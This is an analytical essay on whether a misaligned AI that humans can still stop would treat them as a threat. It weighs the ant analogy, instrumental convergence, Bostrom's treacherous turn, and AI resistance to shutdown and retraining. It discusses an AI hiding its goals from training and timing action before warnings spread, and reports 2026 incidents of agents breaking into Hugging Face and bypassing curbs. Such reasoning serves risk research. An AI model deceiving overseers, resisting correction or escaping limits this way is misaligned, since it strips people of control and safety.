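# Why an AI that has not yet won might see humans as a threat, and endanger them more than other species

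## What is the claim, and what must a reader know to judge it?

Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) worry that misaligned AIs, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend and would reject, could become powerful. An AI can become misaligned without anyone meaning harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Training had rewarded collecting the coin and reaching the spot equally well, and the agent had learned the wrong goal. That error was harmless, but a similar one might not be in a system that can run companies or write its own successors. Much of the literature is about the possibility of a takeover, in which misaligned AIs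 seize effectively all power from humans without their consent.

Why should a takeover cost anyone their life? The usual answer is that a very powerful AI would take no interest in people, and would harm them roughly as a road crew harms the ants under a new road. The claim examined in what follows is a different one. It concerns the time before any takeover, when humans can still stop the AI, and it has three parts:

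1. An AI that can plan and act against humans, but that humans could still stop, has reasons to see them as a danger. They can switch it off, act together against it, or build a rival AI (a second powerful AI with other goals).
2. Those reasons apply to humans and to no other species.
3. So the comparison with ants understates the danger to humans during that time.

The argument needs a third premise, roughly that harming humans would sometimes be the AI's best available response to the danger they pose. The conclusion doesn't follow from the first two premises alone, because seeing someone as dangerous isn't enough reason to kill him. A person with a dangerous neighbour could hide from him, come to terms with him, or take away his gun. The third premise is much easier to doubt than the first two.

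The claim is also conditional. It is about what a misaligned AI would have reason to do, and it leaves open how likely such an AI is. There is very little agreement on that likelihood. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) finds reasonable arguments that misalignment and then takeover are the default outcome unless people make a concerted effort to prevent them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) calls the question controversial and cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least a 50% chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. In *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky put the range of estimates for the risk at about 1% to 99%. Proving the claim would not show that anyone is in danger, so someone who expects developers to solve the problem can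 accept it without alarm.

### Aims, and the reasons that come with them

An AI might "see" humans as a threat without resenting them. For the argument, it is enough that the AI has an aim in the sense used in Karnofsky's essay for Cold Takes, meaning that it makes calculations, choices and plans that it selects to reach a particular state of the world. Deep Blue, the chess computer, aimed at checkmate in this sense, whether or not it wanted anything, because it favoured moves that fitted a plan ending in checkmate.

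His everyday example is an assistant program that can use a web browser and make limited payments from its owner's bank account. The owner asks for a great television at a great price. If the owner closes the program halfway through the search, no television arrives. A system that ranks its plans by whether a television arrives will therefore rank a plan in which it keeps running above an otherwise identical plan in which it stops, although nobody gave it any instruction about its own survival. This reason to keep running is instrumental, meaning that running helps with another goal. Karnofsky thinks that avoiding shutdown would help with almost any unintended aim, and so would controlling more of the world.

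An AI searching for a television has only a weak reason to guard against human interference, because the search takes a few minutes, its owner doesn't want to interrupt it, and resisting him would do the search more harm than good. The reason gets stronger as the aim becomes more ambitious and interference more likely. It can also disappear. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) shaped much of this debate, imagines an AI that expects its programmers to replace it with a new system built around a similar goal. Such an AI may not care whether it survives, he points out in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, since its successor will carry on the work. An AI therefore has this reason to protect itself only where its goal depends on its survival. Critics dispute how far reasons of this kind extend, but the first part of the claim requires only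 that humans can lower the AI's chance of reaching its aim and that a competent planner takes this into account.

### Indifference and where the idea came from

An AI is indifferent to humans if it gives their survival and welfare no weight, for or against. Such an AI could still see humans as a threat, although readers often take the two to be opposites. A chess program has no feelings about its opponent's queen, but it will capture the queen if that helps it win. Similarly, an indifferent AI could have an instrumental reason to disarm humans, or do worse to them. If the claim is right, we can't infer from an AI's indifference that it will harm us only where we happen to be in the way.

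That step owes a lot to a few memorable sentences. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Global Catastrophic Risks* that a badly designed AI neither hates nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Bostrom's 2014 book describes humans as "conveniently located atoms". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes that passage next to a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that an AI which wipes us out probably "doesn't care about us much either way". Yudkowsky later made the point to the economist Bryan Caplan with the example of an AI that makes paperclips. Caplan (2016) reproduces it under the heading of "instrumental convergence", the idea that very different goals give reasons for the same intermediate steps. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of steps, still finds the premise that most possible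 goals have no place for humans in 14 chains from 12 speakers. But Bostrom's book also gives an account in which humans matter a great deal to the AI, at least for a while.

### Early-stage and dominant

The account comes from the chapter "Is the default outcome doom?", which the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014) judged the most important in the book, though it questioned some of the reasoning. In Bostrom's story, driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians over some decades, and each time the remedy is a smarter system. Engineers conclude, from good data, that smarter means safer. A team then tests a promising general AI in a closed environment, finds that it behaves better as it becomes more capable, and lets it out. But the pattern no longer holds, because the AI cooperates while it is weak only to serve its goals, and once it is strong enough it strikes without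 warning or provocation. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn.

An AI might begin plotting against humans only after it becomes more capable. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, an AI's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy, and for a long time the best method it can find is to do good work and be pleasant. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work more reliably. It goes ahead if it is already too strong for anyone to stop, but otherwise it may hide the plan until nobody can resist.

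*Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for safety research, gives two thresholds for the turn. An agent crosses one when it can take by force what it previously had to obtain by trade and cooperation, and the other when it can resist operators who try to shut it down or change its goals. Both thresholds depend on how strong the other side is, so this report distinguishes between early-stage and dominant AIs. An early-stage AI can plan and act against humans, but humans could still stop it. A dominant AI is an AI, or a group of AIs, that humans can no longer stop or seriously hinder.

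These terms describe a balance of power rather than a level of intelligence. The same model can be in a stronger or weaker position depending on what its owners connect it to. Bengio and colleagues point to how critical the systems it touches are, what resources it can reach, and what it has permission to do. A model with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Human preparation matters too, since a government that can quickly cut power to data centres keeps more AIs in the early stage than one that cannot. Rendall and colleagues write that the only chance to stop a determined AI would come before it reached superintelligence, meaning before it far surpassed humans. That is reasonable shorthand if great intelligence brings power quickly. But a brilliant system on one isolated machine, with someone ready to switch it off, is still early-stage,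 and a collection of unremarkable systems that together ran the power grid and the army might be dominant. The boundary is also blurry, and an AI would act on its own estimate of which side it was on, even if that estimate was wrong.

Bostrom's account of the treacherous turn gives the claim only limited support. In it, humans matter to a weak AI because they could still resist it, but the AI responds by behaving well. If humans can end the AI, it has a reason to want them out of the way and also a reason not to provoke them. The account doesn't establish which reason is stronger before the AI is sure of victory.

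### Losing control, mass death, extinction

"AI catastrophe" can mean at least three things: humans lose control of AI systems or of their own future, a large part of humanity dies while the rest survive, or everyone dies. An argument for one of these does not necessarily support the next.

Official definitions mostly concern control, and none of those cited here requires a death. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts as a loss-of-control scenario any case in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". Bengio and colleagues' definition, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts, also covers cases where regaining control is possible but extremely costly. That paper adds that even a permanent loss of control need not end in extinction, and might instead lead to outcomes ranging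 from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity.

Loss of control also has more than one meaning. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguish losing control of an AI from losing control of what people care about, such as a reliable food supply. They argue that AI far below superintelligence can gradually cause the second kind of loss through disruption alone, even if no AI gains control in people's place. They also summarise the philosopher Adam Bales's three forms of disempowerment. In domination, AIs actively exercise power over humans. In incapacitation, AIs undermine people's power to get desirable things. In disenfranchisement, AIs play the key role in deciding humanity's future, though people might still be comfortable and well fed.

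Writers on the subject do group these outcomes together. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) uses the single label "AGI takeover catastrophe" for a takeover that leads to loss of control over the future, to disenfranchisement or to extinction (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people). That is harmless for the paper's purpose, which is to weigh takeover against human misuse of AI, but it would be misleading here. If an early-stage AI has reason to fear interference, it most directly has reason to remove humans' ability to interfere, which would mean a loss of human control. To conclude that it would cause mass death, one must also show that killing is an easier or surer way to remove that ability than the alternatives. To conclude that it would cause extinction, one must show that the last survivors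 would be worth pursuing, even though they may pose no threat.

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the AI researcher Andrew Critch and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman imagine a scenario in which the three outcomes happen at different times. An AI that runs content for a social media company works out that events beyond its control could end it, such as humans shutting it off or a disaster killing the humans who supply its electricity. It acquires broader abilities and, with a second AI, announces that the two now control the internet and many of the world's robots. Some humans accept the new rulers and others fight, and a large part of humanity dies in the war. The survivors lead pleasant lives, with entertainment to keep them quiet. Only later, when a robot economy can run without people, do the AIs start to use the living world, including humans,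 as fuel and building material.

### Killing on purpose and killing as a by-product

That scenario is one of five categories in Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy of events in which all or almost all humans die because of AI. If no one intended to kill, they classify the event as unintentional. Otherwise, they classify it by who held the intent: a state, an institution, a few individuals, or an AI. Every event fits at least one category, and they assign an event that fits more than one to the earliest category it fits.

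In Critch and Tsimerman's unintentional case, robots come to do most of the work and most of the buying. Solar panels earn more than crops, so they replace farmland, and most people starve though nobody intended it. In the state case, rival armies program their red lines into fleets of automated drones, and crossing one line leads to crossing another until the war is global. The institutional case is a conflict between robotics companies and governments. In the individual case, small groups who want humanity dead use AI to plan for it. The social media AI is the fifth case. Critch and Tsimerman borrow the rule of transferred intent from homicide law, so if someone means to kill only some people and nearly everyone dies as a result, the whole event counts as intentional.

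The taxonomy shows how many routes to mass death involve no hostile machine, but its AI category is too coarse for judging the claim about threats. That category covers the whole social media story, in which the AIs have two different motives. At the start, the AI acts because of what humans might do to it. By the end, humans are raw material, as in Yudkowsky's line. Even the unintentional case includes a little deliberate killing, where some of the starving attempt violent protests to regain control and the machines kill them "as pests".

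A more precise test is whether the plan would still succeed if the victims somehow survived. If so, their deaths are a by-product. The solar panels, for example, would work just as well if the farmers found food elsewhere. But if survivors would go on to undo the plan, the AI kills them on purpose, because of what they can do. Only deliberate killing of this kind supports the claim that an early-stage AI endangers humans more than other species. By-product deaths don't support it, because covering a field with solar panels harms the hares living there as much as the farmer.

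## Are humans to a powerful AI what ants are to humans?

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave an early version of the ant comparison in 2015, when he answered questions about AI on Reddit. A teacher of AI had written to him about students who thought he was warning of evil machines. Hawking replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence" (reproduced in Tegmark, *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*, 2015). Someone in charge of a hydroelectric project probably doesn't hate ants, he wrote, but if the project will flood an anthill, that is too bad for the ants. He used the passage again in his last book, and the World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) quotes it from there.

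In a June 2016 conference talk, *Can we build AI without losing control over it*, the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris made a similar comparison. He said that people step over ants on the pavement and sometimes take pains not to hurt them, but when ants seriously conflict with a goal, such as putting up a building, "we annihilate them without a qualm" (Harris 2016, transcript at Digitalcast).

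Elon Musk compared humans to ants in the path of a road in the documentary *Do You Trust This Computer?*, which premiered in Los Angeles in April 2018 (Holley, 2018, *Elon Musk issues stark warning about artificial intelligence*). Road builders don't hate the ants, he said, and an AI with a goal would likewise destroy humanity without hating it. Live Science's *Elon Musk Worries That AI Research Will Create an 'Immortal Dictator'* quotes him more fully, including the words "No hard feelings". In a podcast excerpted in Picciano's *Elon Musk Podcast*, the journalist Kara Swisher reminded Musk that he had once told her AI would treat people like house cats, and had later switched to anthills. Musk answered that he only meant that AI needn't hate us to destroy us, and added that this was "a risk not a prediction".

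People still use the comparison. In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a 2026 book, the biophysicist Gregory Stock finds it plausible that within 200 years "we might seem like ants" to superintelligences, though he doesn't expect them to get rid of us. The American Conservative's *Will AI Kill Us All*, by a writer on politics and national security, calls it "the so-called ant hill analogy" and replaces the road with a skyscraper.

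### No hatred, and no attention

All these versions share the same short argument. Someone has a project, some creatures are in the way, and the project goes ahead. Nobody hates the creatures, so a machine wouldn't need to hate us to harm us. This is a good argument against the view that AI could be dangerous only if it were malicious, because everyone accepts that people flood and pave over anthills without malice.

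But several writers go further and say that a powerful AI would pay us no attention. Musk said in the documentary that the AI would destroy us "without even thinking about it". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence*, quotes Yudkowsky's skyscraper version from an interview with the journalist Ezra Klein, and takes it to mean that we will be so puny that the machines "won't consider us at all". (Newport doesn't accept this view, and complains that Yudkowsky never shows how anyone would build such a machine.) An AI could lack hatred and still pay attention to us, as the example of the chess program and the queen shows. Whether it would ignore us depends on what we could do to it. The stories of the road and the dam don't help answer that, because the ants in them can't do anything to the humans.

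In the same set of answers, Hawking said that a very intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive, whatever its goal. He concluded only that it might take resources away from people. But if the AI has a reason to survive, it also has a reason to care who could end it, which dam builders have never had to consider with ants.

### Would people trade with ants if they could?

The comparison also comes up in arguments about bargaining. When one person suggests that an advanced AI might trade with us instead of killing us, another answers, "We don't trade with ants." Katja Grace (2023), a researcher who writes for AI Impacts, a project on the future of AI, thinks this reply is wrong about ants. It implies that ants have nothing we want, and that if they did, we could just take it. She objects that trade mostly consists of one side doing something the other needs, which is hard to steal,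 and that killing the ants would get us only their dirt and small amounts of our own food.

Grace suggests that ants could clean pipes and the outsides of tall buildings, carry glue to a crack in a pipe, and dig a tunnel for a new pipe without anyone having to dig up the garden. They could check inside walls for smoke and foundations for rot. They could also leave our houses, which would save us the trouble of killing them. Farmers have used ants against pests since about the year 400.

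Grace then works out what such labour might cost. An ant eats about 2 milligrams of food a day, so a million ants eat about 2 kilograms, which is about $3 worth of sugar. Ants usually gather more than they eat, so she raises the daily wage to $5. She estimates how much a colony could carry from meat ants, which take weeks to strip a carcass. If they need three weeks for a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot, a small marsupial, they carry off about 70 grams a day. She guesses that a small cafeteria drops less than 50 grams of crumbs a day, the weight of one bread roll. The colony could therefore keep the floor clean for about $5 a day, while light cleaning by people costs about $35 an hour in the United States.

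These figures don't fit together well. A colony that ate 2 kilograms a day could not live on 70 grams of bandicoot, so either the meat ants have plenty of other food or there are far fewer than a million of them. If there are fewer, their wage should be lower, which would help Grace's argument. She presents the numbers as guesses, and regards floors as one of the jobs at which ants have the least advantage over people.

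Grace argues that we don't hire ants because we can't communicate with them. We can't tell them what we want or that we would pay for it, and perhaps they lack the concepts to understand the offer or the memory to keep a promise. Even a little communication would make some trades possible. If we could offer the ants in a kitchen a plate of honey in the garden in return for all leaving at once, both sides would gain. An AI will be able to talk to us, so the main obstacle to trading with ants would be missing. Grace concedes that the AI might have many concepts we lack, but we wouldn't need them to understand an offer like "go over there and we won't kill you".

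She also concedes that humans could end up less useful to AI than ants are to us. Ants can do many things that we can't, while at some point there may be nothing that people do better than AI. But she denies that this must happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful. A very powerful AI might still have niche uses for people for a while.

### Bees, slaves and horses

Grace's critics could point to bees. Beekeepers find bees useful, but they manage them without negotiating. They breed bees for docility, truck hives from place to place, calm the bees with smoke, replace their honey with sugar syrup, and destroy a queen or a whole colony when that suits the business. If an AI found us useful, it might manage us in the same way.

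This objection to Grace isn't decisive, because we can't communicate with bees any better than with ants. She could say that beekeepers would bargain with bees if the bees could understand an offer. Slavery is a harder case for her, because enslaved people could talk, understand an offer and keep a promise, and their work was very valuable, yet their owners still took it by force. Communication makes trade possible, but the stronger side will prefer trade only if force would take more effort, carry more risk or get it less. We get little from ants by force because we have no way to command them, but an AI could command people.

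Still, a beekeeper wants live bees. If the bee comparison is right, people lose control of their lives, perhaps permanently, but the AI has a reason to keep many of them alive while they are useful. That outcome is bad, but better than the one in Musk's story.

Humans could also stop being useful to an AI. People kept millions of horses to pull carts and carry messages, and stopped when they had engines. The principle of comparative advantage says that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. An AI could therefore gain more by trading with us than by leaving us alone, but it might gain still more by using our land and energy for machines that do the same work with less. Grace's argument gives some reason to expect that people would stay useful for longer than the ant comparison suggests, but it doesn't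 show that they would stay useful indefinitely.

Our ability to communicate makes us better trading partners than ants, but it also makes us more dangerous to an AI, because we can discuss with one another how to switch it off.

### Ants in charge of humans

In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supposes that ants had somehow been able to align humans with their interests, so that humans did what the ants themselves would want. He asks how the ants could have done this well, and answers with seven fictional memoirs by ant-aligned humans.

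In the first, people build bridges for the colonies and kill anteaters with spears, and have no interest in anything else. When the ants start dying of a disease, the people don't understand what is happening and carry on with their tasks. In the second, people have more freedom and get satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms so they can release the animals beside the colonies and spear them, usually in time. The ants would hate this if they understood it, but they could never have ruled it out in advance, because they have no concept of a farm.

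The next three memoirs are about stricter rules. In one, people may study the world in their spare time but may act only as before. In another, they may only give the ants information. In the third, they may act on what they learn only in ways that an ant would recognise. In each memoir a fungus arrives and the people work out what it is, but the colonies still collapse. People can do little for the ants if they may redirect infected ones but may not develop an antifungal drug.

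Conitzer then loosens the rules again. In the sixth memoir, people may not touch the sacred anthill but may do anything else to protect it, so they fill Mars with laboratories and prepare to spread through the galaxy to keep one species on one planet safe. In the last memoir, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they could understand what humans understand. After some controversy, it decides to send a few ants away at close to the speed of light so that they can watch the other colonies develop faster.

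In these stories, Conitzer assumes that people follow the ants' rules, and nobody fears the ants. The results are still poor, or at best very odd. The ants have to write their instructions in terms of bridges and predators, but many of the options that matter most to them involve medicine, farming or space travel. People would be in the same position with an AI as far above them as they are above ants. They couldn't list its options, so they couldn't say which ones to forbid.

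If an AI were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, it would be harder to predict what it would do about people it wanted out of the way than if it were closer to our own level. It might have a bloodless way of making them harmless that we can't imagine, or an equally unimaginable use for the planet that leaves no room for us. We can't be confident that killing people would be its best option, or that it wouldn't be, because we may understand its options no better than ants understand antifungal drugs.

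Conitzer accepts that the analogy is "very much broken" in some respects. Ants could never have aligned us, and humans and ants both evolved, whereas we make AI. He also doubts that alignment researchers usually have in mind a gap as wide as the one between humans and ants. They may be thinking of a system that far outdoes people in speed, scale or engineering but is still worse than them at other things, and perhaps couldn't even keep itself running for more than a year. Such a system could be a catastrophe, he thinks, and it might arrive before anyone could build a superintelligence. People would also have some chance of stopping it.

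### What ants cannot do

Four differences between ants and people matter for the claim that an early-stage AI would see humans as a threat. Ants did not build us, and they can't switch us off, organise against us, or make a competitor to us.

We build the AI ourselves, which is partly good news. If ants had designed the human brain, they might have made us as fond of ants as we are of puppies, and AI developers are trying to do something similar. But the claim is about misaligned AIs, where this attempt has at least partly failed. For such an AI, it matters more that its developers may find the fault and try to retrain it.

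The other three differences all give the AI reason to see humans as a threat. People could stop an AI in the middle of its work and make sure that it never finishes, whereas an ant can sting a road builder but can't stop the job. People who lost their homes to a bulldozer would also warn others further along the route, who would block the road. Ants cooperate very well within a colony, but colonies don't help each other in this way. Finally, people could build a rival AI. To do something comparable, ants would have to breed a second species as clever as we are, with its own plans for the land.

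Suppose the ants in Musk's story had built the road crew, held the key to the bulldozers, and could assemble another crew if this one disappointed them. The foreman still wouldn't hate ants, but he could no longer start the engine without thinking about them, and he might want to deal with the anthill even if the road went nowhere near it. He might bargain with the ants, steal the key, or flatten the nest. He would clearly have a reason to do something, though which of these he should do is a further question.

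In the original story, an ant's safety depends on where it lives, but once the ants are a threat, it depends on what they can do. Similarly, living far from any data centre would protect people from an AI that merely wanted land, but might not protect them from one that feared interference. The second kind of AI also has much more reason to worry about engineers, governments and armies than about a remote fishing village. This difference from ants gives an early-stage AI a reason to act against some humans, but showing that it has a reason to act against all of them takes more argument.

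Even Stock, who uses the comparison, soon drops it. He imagines a middling AI deciding how to handle humanity. It expects to win any fight easily, but notes that people "might cause some damage" with their weapons, so it decides to deceive them into serving it, watch them closely and get control of their weapons. Stock means the passage to be reassuring, and on the question of survival it is, since the AI keeps its servants. But the AI is guarding against people's weapons, and although people deceive ants too, with poisoned bait that the ants take for food, they don't do it for fear of the ants' weapons.

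### But there are still plenty of ants

Some people find the comparison less frightening than Hawking meant it to be. We are far more powerful than ants, but we haven't tried to exterminate them. We kill the ones in the kitchen and on the building site and leave the rest alone, and these people see no reason why a powerful AI should treat us worse.

This shows that indifference plus power need not lead to extinction. But ants survive partly for reasons that may not apply to humans living alongside a powerful AI. Our projects still cover only part of the land, and an ant colony needs very little of what is left. We also need air, water and plants, so a planet that we keep fit for ourselves is usually fit for ants. An AI may need none of these. Stock points out that AI "abhors water" and does best in a cold vacuum, and he infers that it would rather live in space than compete with us for the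 Earth. He may be right, but if an AI that doesn't need a living planet stays here and its factories keep growing, it has no reason of its own to preserve one.

Ants have also fared better than many other species, which died out because people cleared their forests or drained their marshes. People hated those species no more than they hate ants. And although ants have survived as a group, people still destroy colonies when they build roads. Humanity could fare as well as ants have and still suffer an enormous number of deaths.

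In any case, the reply can reassure us only about an AI that has nothing to fear from us. Wolves are a better guide to how people treat animals they consider dangerous. Farmers and governments in Britain and North America set out to get rid of wolves, which killed livestock, and over large areas they succeeded. They hunted wolves even where nobody wanted to build anything. Wolves couldn't negotiate or promise to leave the sheep alone, so their fate doesn't settle what an AI would do about people. But it does show that staying out of people's way isn't enough to protect an animal they consider dangerous.

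The ant comparison therefore fits a dominant AI. Humans are no danger to such an AI, and if it is also indifferent to them, they matter to it only as obstacles, material, or labor. An early version of the comparison appears in H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*, where it also describes a side that has already won. Just after announcing that humanity is beaten, a soldier tells the narrator that the Martian invasion never was a war, "any more than there's war between man and ants".

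The ant comparison doesn't fit an early-stage AI, which humans could still stop. Such an AI has to take account of people even when they are nowhere near its projects, but we can't infer from the comparison whether this would leave them worse off than ants. An AI that is afraid of being switched off may attack, or it may go out of its way to be agreeable, like the AI in Bostrom's "treacherous turn" scenario before it turns on humans. Which it does depends on how much harm people could really do to it, and how quickly.

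## What could humans do to an AI that has not yet won?

People could keep an early-stage AI from its goal by switching it off, retraining it to pursue something else, acting together against it after a warning, or building a rival AI. A company can switch off or retrain its AI without outside help, as long as it still controls the machines the AI runs on. Acting together or building a rival takes more people, but might still work after the company has lost control.

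### Switching it off

Bostrom (2012) gave an early statement of instrumental convergence, and survival is the most obvious intermediate step it covers. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) illustrates this in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* with the computer scientist Stuart Russell's example that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead.

Tarsney tries to make the idea exact. He represents an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in a set of possible outcomes. He represents its final goals as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how much the agent values it. We don't know what goals a future AI will have, so he supposes that the numbers are random, with no outcome favoured in advance. He can then ask whether most of the resulting agents would make a particular choice.

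Shutdown would probably keep an AI from the outcome it ranks highest, because it leaves the AI with only one possible outcome. Suppose an AI can bring about any one of nine outcomes if it keeps running, and shutdown always leads to a tenth. If there are no ties, each of the ten is equally likely to be the one the AI ranks highest, so there is a 9 in 10 chance that it does best by running. With *n* outcomes open to a running AI, the chance is *n*/(*n* + 1). This is true even if the AI doesn't value running for its own sake.

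The example compares running with not running, so the 9 in 10 isn't the chance that an AI would resist being switched off. Once people have decided to switch an AI off, it must choose between resisting and complying, and resistance might fail. The kind of shutdown also matters. The AI loses a day if the developers keep a copy and restart it tomorrow with the same goal, but it loses everything it could have done later if they delete every copy.

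### Retraining it

Retraining can be worse for an AI's goal than shutdown. If people switch off an AI that makes paperclips, the paperclips it has made are still there. Tarsney imagines its goal changing instead from maximizing the number of paperclips to minimizing it. The AI would then presumably start melting them down, as skilfully as it once made them. Bostrom describes an AI that doesn't mind being replaced because its successor will carry on its work, but here the successor would work against the original goal.

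*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to protect its goals. On this view, an agent that drops a goal isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has, because it no longer has that one. This seems a good reply to the claim that a rational AI could never change its goals. It is less convincing about retraining, which people carry out. Until they do, the AI still has the old goal and can predict that the retrained system will do less to achieve it. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence*, though sceptical of much of Bostrom's argument, also finds that agents with randomly selected desires would lean towards choices that preserve those desires.

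Retraining is also limited because people can correct only the faults they find. In his essay for Cold Takes, Karnofsky worries that developers will penalise the deception they detect and unintentionally reward the deception they miss. Such training might leave an AI just as attached to its goal and better at hiding it. The people who threaten the AI are therefore mostly those who can tell what its real goal is.

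### Do most goals really favour seeking power?

Everything so far concerns what would help an AI reach its goal. That doesn't show that the AI will do it, as the philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Many people want a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world, so it would take much more to show that an AI would pursue power so far that humanity permanently lost its own.

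A misaligned AI might not share Thorstad's scruples. He replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that valued people drinking green tea slightly too much would be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. The argument works only if the AI gives far too little weight to human disempowerment, or values something else so much that it outweighs everything humans stand to lose.

Thorstad accepts that training goes wrong in smaller ways. One agent, rewarded when few tomato plants looked dry, learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering them. But he thinks that no known case comes close to the kind of error that would cause catastrophe, and that many involve very simple systems. He argues that more capable models understand what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he calls far from the best, whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research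 if it were superintelligent and its sole aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons.

That answer is weak evidence. A model may know what a decent person would say and still act differently when running a laboratory. A model that intended harm would also give the same answer since, as Thorstad himself observes, a system that wanted to disempower people would hardly tell them so. Still, he is right that somebody has to show why an AI would be so badly misaligned, and that pointing out how useful power is doesn't show it.

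Other researchers have tried to prove that AIs will tend to seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues model an agent's power as its ability to reach valuable states in the future, and try to show that most ways of rewarding an agent favour keeping its options open. Thorstad argued in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) that the leading theorems face five challenges. Tarsney, who is friendlier to the idea, thinks the theorems assume too much about the agent's goals and surroundings. For instance, they treat the agent as maximising a sum of rewards in which later rewards count for less.

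Tarsney's own framework makes fewer assumptions about goals. With it, he finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but he also proves that an agent's options often can't be ranked by how much power they give. An AI might have to choose between a larger bank balance and an influential friend, and which gave it more power could depend on what it wanted to do. He thinks the idea is more informative about agents that have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. It therefore gives less support to the claim about early-stage AIs, since many of them won't have that chance.

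Shutdown is an easier case than power in general, though, because an AI that is off has less of every kind of power, so nobody has to weigh one kind against another. A fairly modest part of the argument therefore survives. People who can switch off or retrain an AI can keep it from many of the goals it might have, and a competent planner will take that into account. Whether it then does anything to those people depends on how ambitious its goal is and what else it cares about. An AI with a short task, or one that cares a good deal about obeying people, could recognise the danger to its goal and accept it.

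Gallow also reports a bias towards choices that leave less up to chance. Humans are unpredictable, so an AI might prefer a world in which they can't interfere. But fighting them is also a gamble, and doing what they ask might be safer.

### Acting together after a warning

An engineer with access to the right switch can stop an AI that runs in one building, but if the AI has copied itself elsewhere, no one person or organisation can stop it. The laboratory that made it knows how it behaves, but perhaps not where the copies are. The companies that own the data centres can cut the power, but may not know that one of their customers is an AI. Governments can order the laboratory and the companies to act, and can ask other governments to do the same, though they usually know less than the laboratory or the companies. Other laboratories can check whether the AI is using their systems too. Because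 each group has knowledge or powers that the others lack, they are much more dangerous to the AI when they work together.

Suppose an AI has copies running in ten data centres and needs only one to carry on. If each operator has an independent 90% chance of finding and stopping its own copy, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.9^10, or about 35%. Now suppose the first operator to find a copy tells the others what to look for. At least one operator will almost certainly find a copy, because the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. The outcome then depends on whether the warning reaches the others in time and whether they all act on it.

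If an AI in this position is going to act, it would do better to act before the warning spreads, while each of the ten operators would still have to find it without knowing what to look for. If it thinks someone is about to discover it, it may have little time left. But it also has a reason to avoid doing anything that would raise the alarm, and which reason is stronger depends on its chances of winning a fight.

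People might not recognise a warning. Karnofsky compares the problem to spotting a coup, because the plotters hide what they are doing. He expects any signs to be confusing and to appear while companies are rushing to release products. A failed attack would be much harder to misread. A commenter on AI safety researcher Nate Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) thinks the first AI to try to eradicate humanity may well be too weak to succeed. The survivors would presumably guard the next AI far more carefully. An AI that attacks too early therefore puts its own goal at risk and makes that goal harder to achieve for any later AI that shares it.

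### The pauses of 2026

In 2026 two of the leading AI companies stopped some of their own work for safety reasons. On 11–13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July and moved to contain them (OpenAI, August 2026, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*). It later paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold until 28 August (OpenAI, September 2026, *Path to Astra*). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding what works. Anthropic announced that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks (Anthropic, August 2026, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*).

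OpenAI went further in September, after another incident. Press Trust of India quoted the company's decision to pause all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, September 2026). The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). Reuters added that the company had dropped the October release of a model that didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026).

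So developers can still stop work on some of the most capable AIs, even at considerable commercial cost. But OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were behind the July attack until a week after it ended. That is quick for a company investigating a break-in, but software that can run in many copies at once can do a lot in a week.

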